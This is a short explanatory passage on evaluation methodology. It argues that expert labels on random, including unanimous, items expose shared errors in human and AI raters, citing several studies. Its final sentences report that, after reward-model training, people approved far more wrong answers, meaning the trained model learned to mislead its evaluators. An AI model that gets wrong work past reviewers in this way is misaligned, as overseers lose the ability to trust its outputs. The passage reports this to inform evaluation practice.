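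Expert labels can reveal biases that nobody has noticed if the experts see the right items. Shared errors are most common where raters agree, so experts need a random sample that includes unanimous items, rather than only the disputed items that developers might naturally send them. When all nine of Kohli's AI judges gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Narayanan also found that crowd ratings in SummEval had high agreement but were almost unrelated to the experts' ratings. If experts checked 200 unanimous items and found 18 wrong, the developer could estimate the error rate for such items at roughly 5% to 13%, and could look for what the 18 had in common.

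Expert labels are more useful for replacing wrong labels and finding errors that need a new rubric or a different rater than for correcting raters' biases. In Hamburg, correcting students' biases with some of the assistants' marks didn't help. Checks against expert labels also have to continue as the model changes. In Wen and colleagues' reading task with the general reward model, people approved 47% of the wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards.
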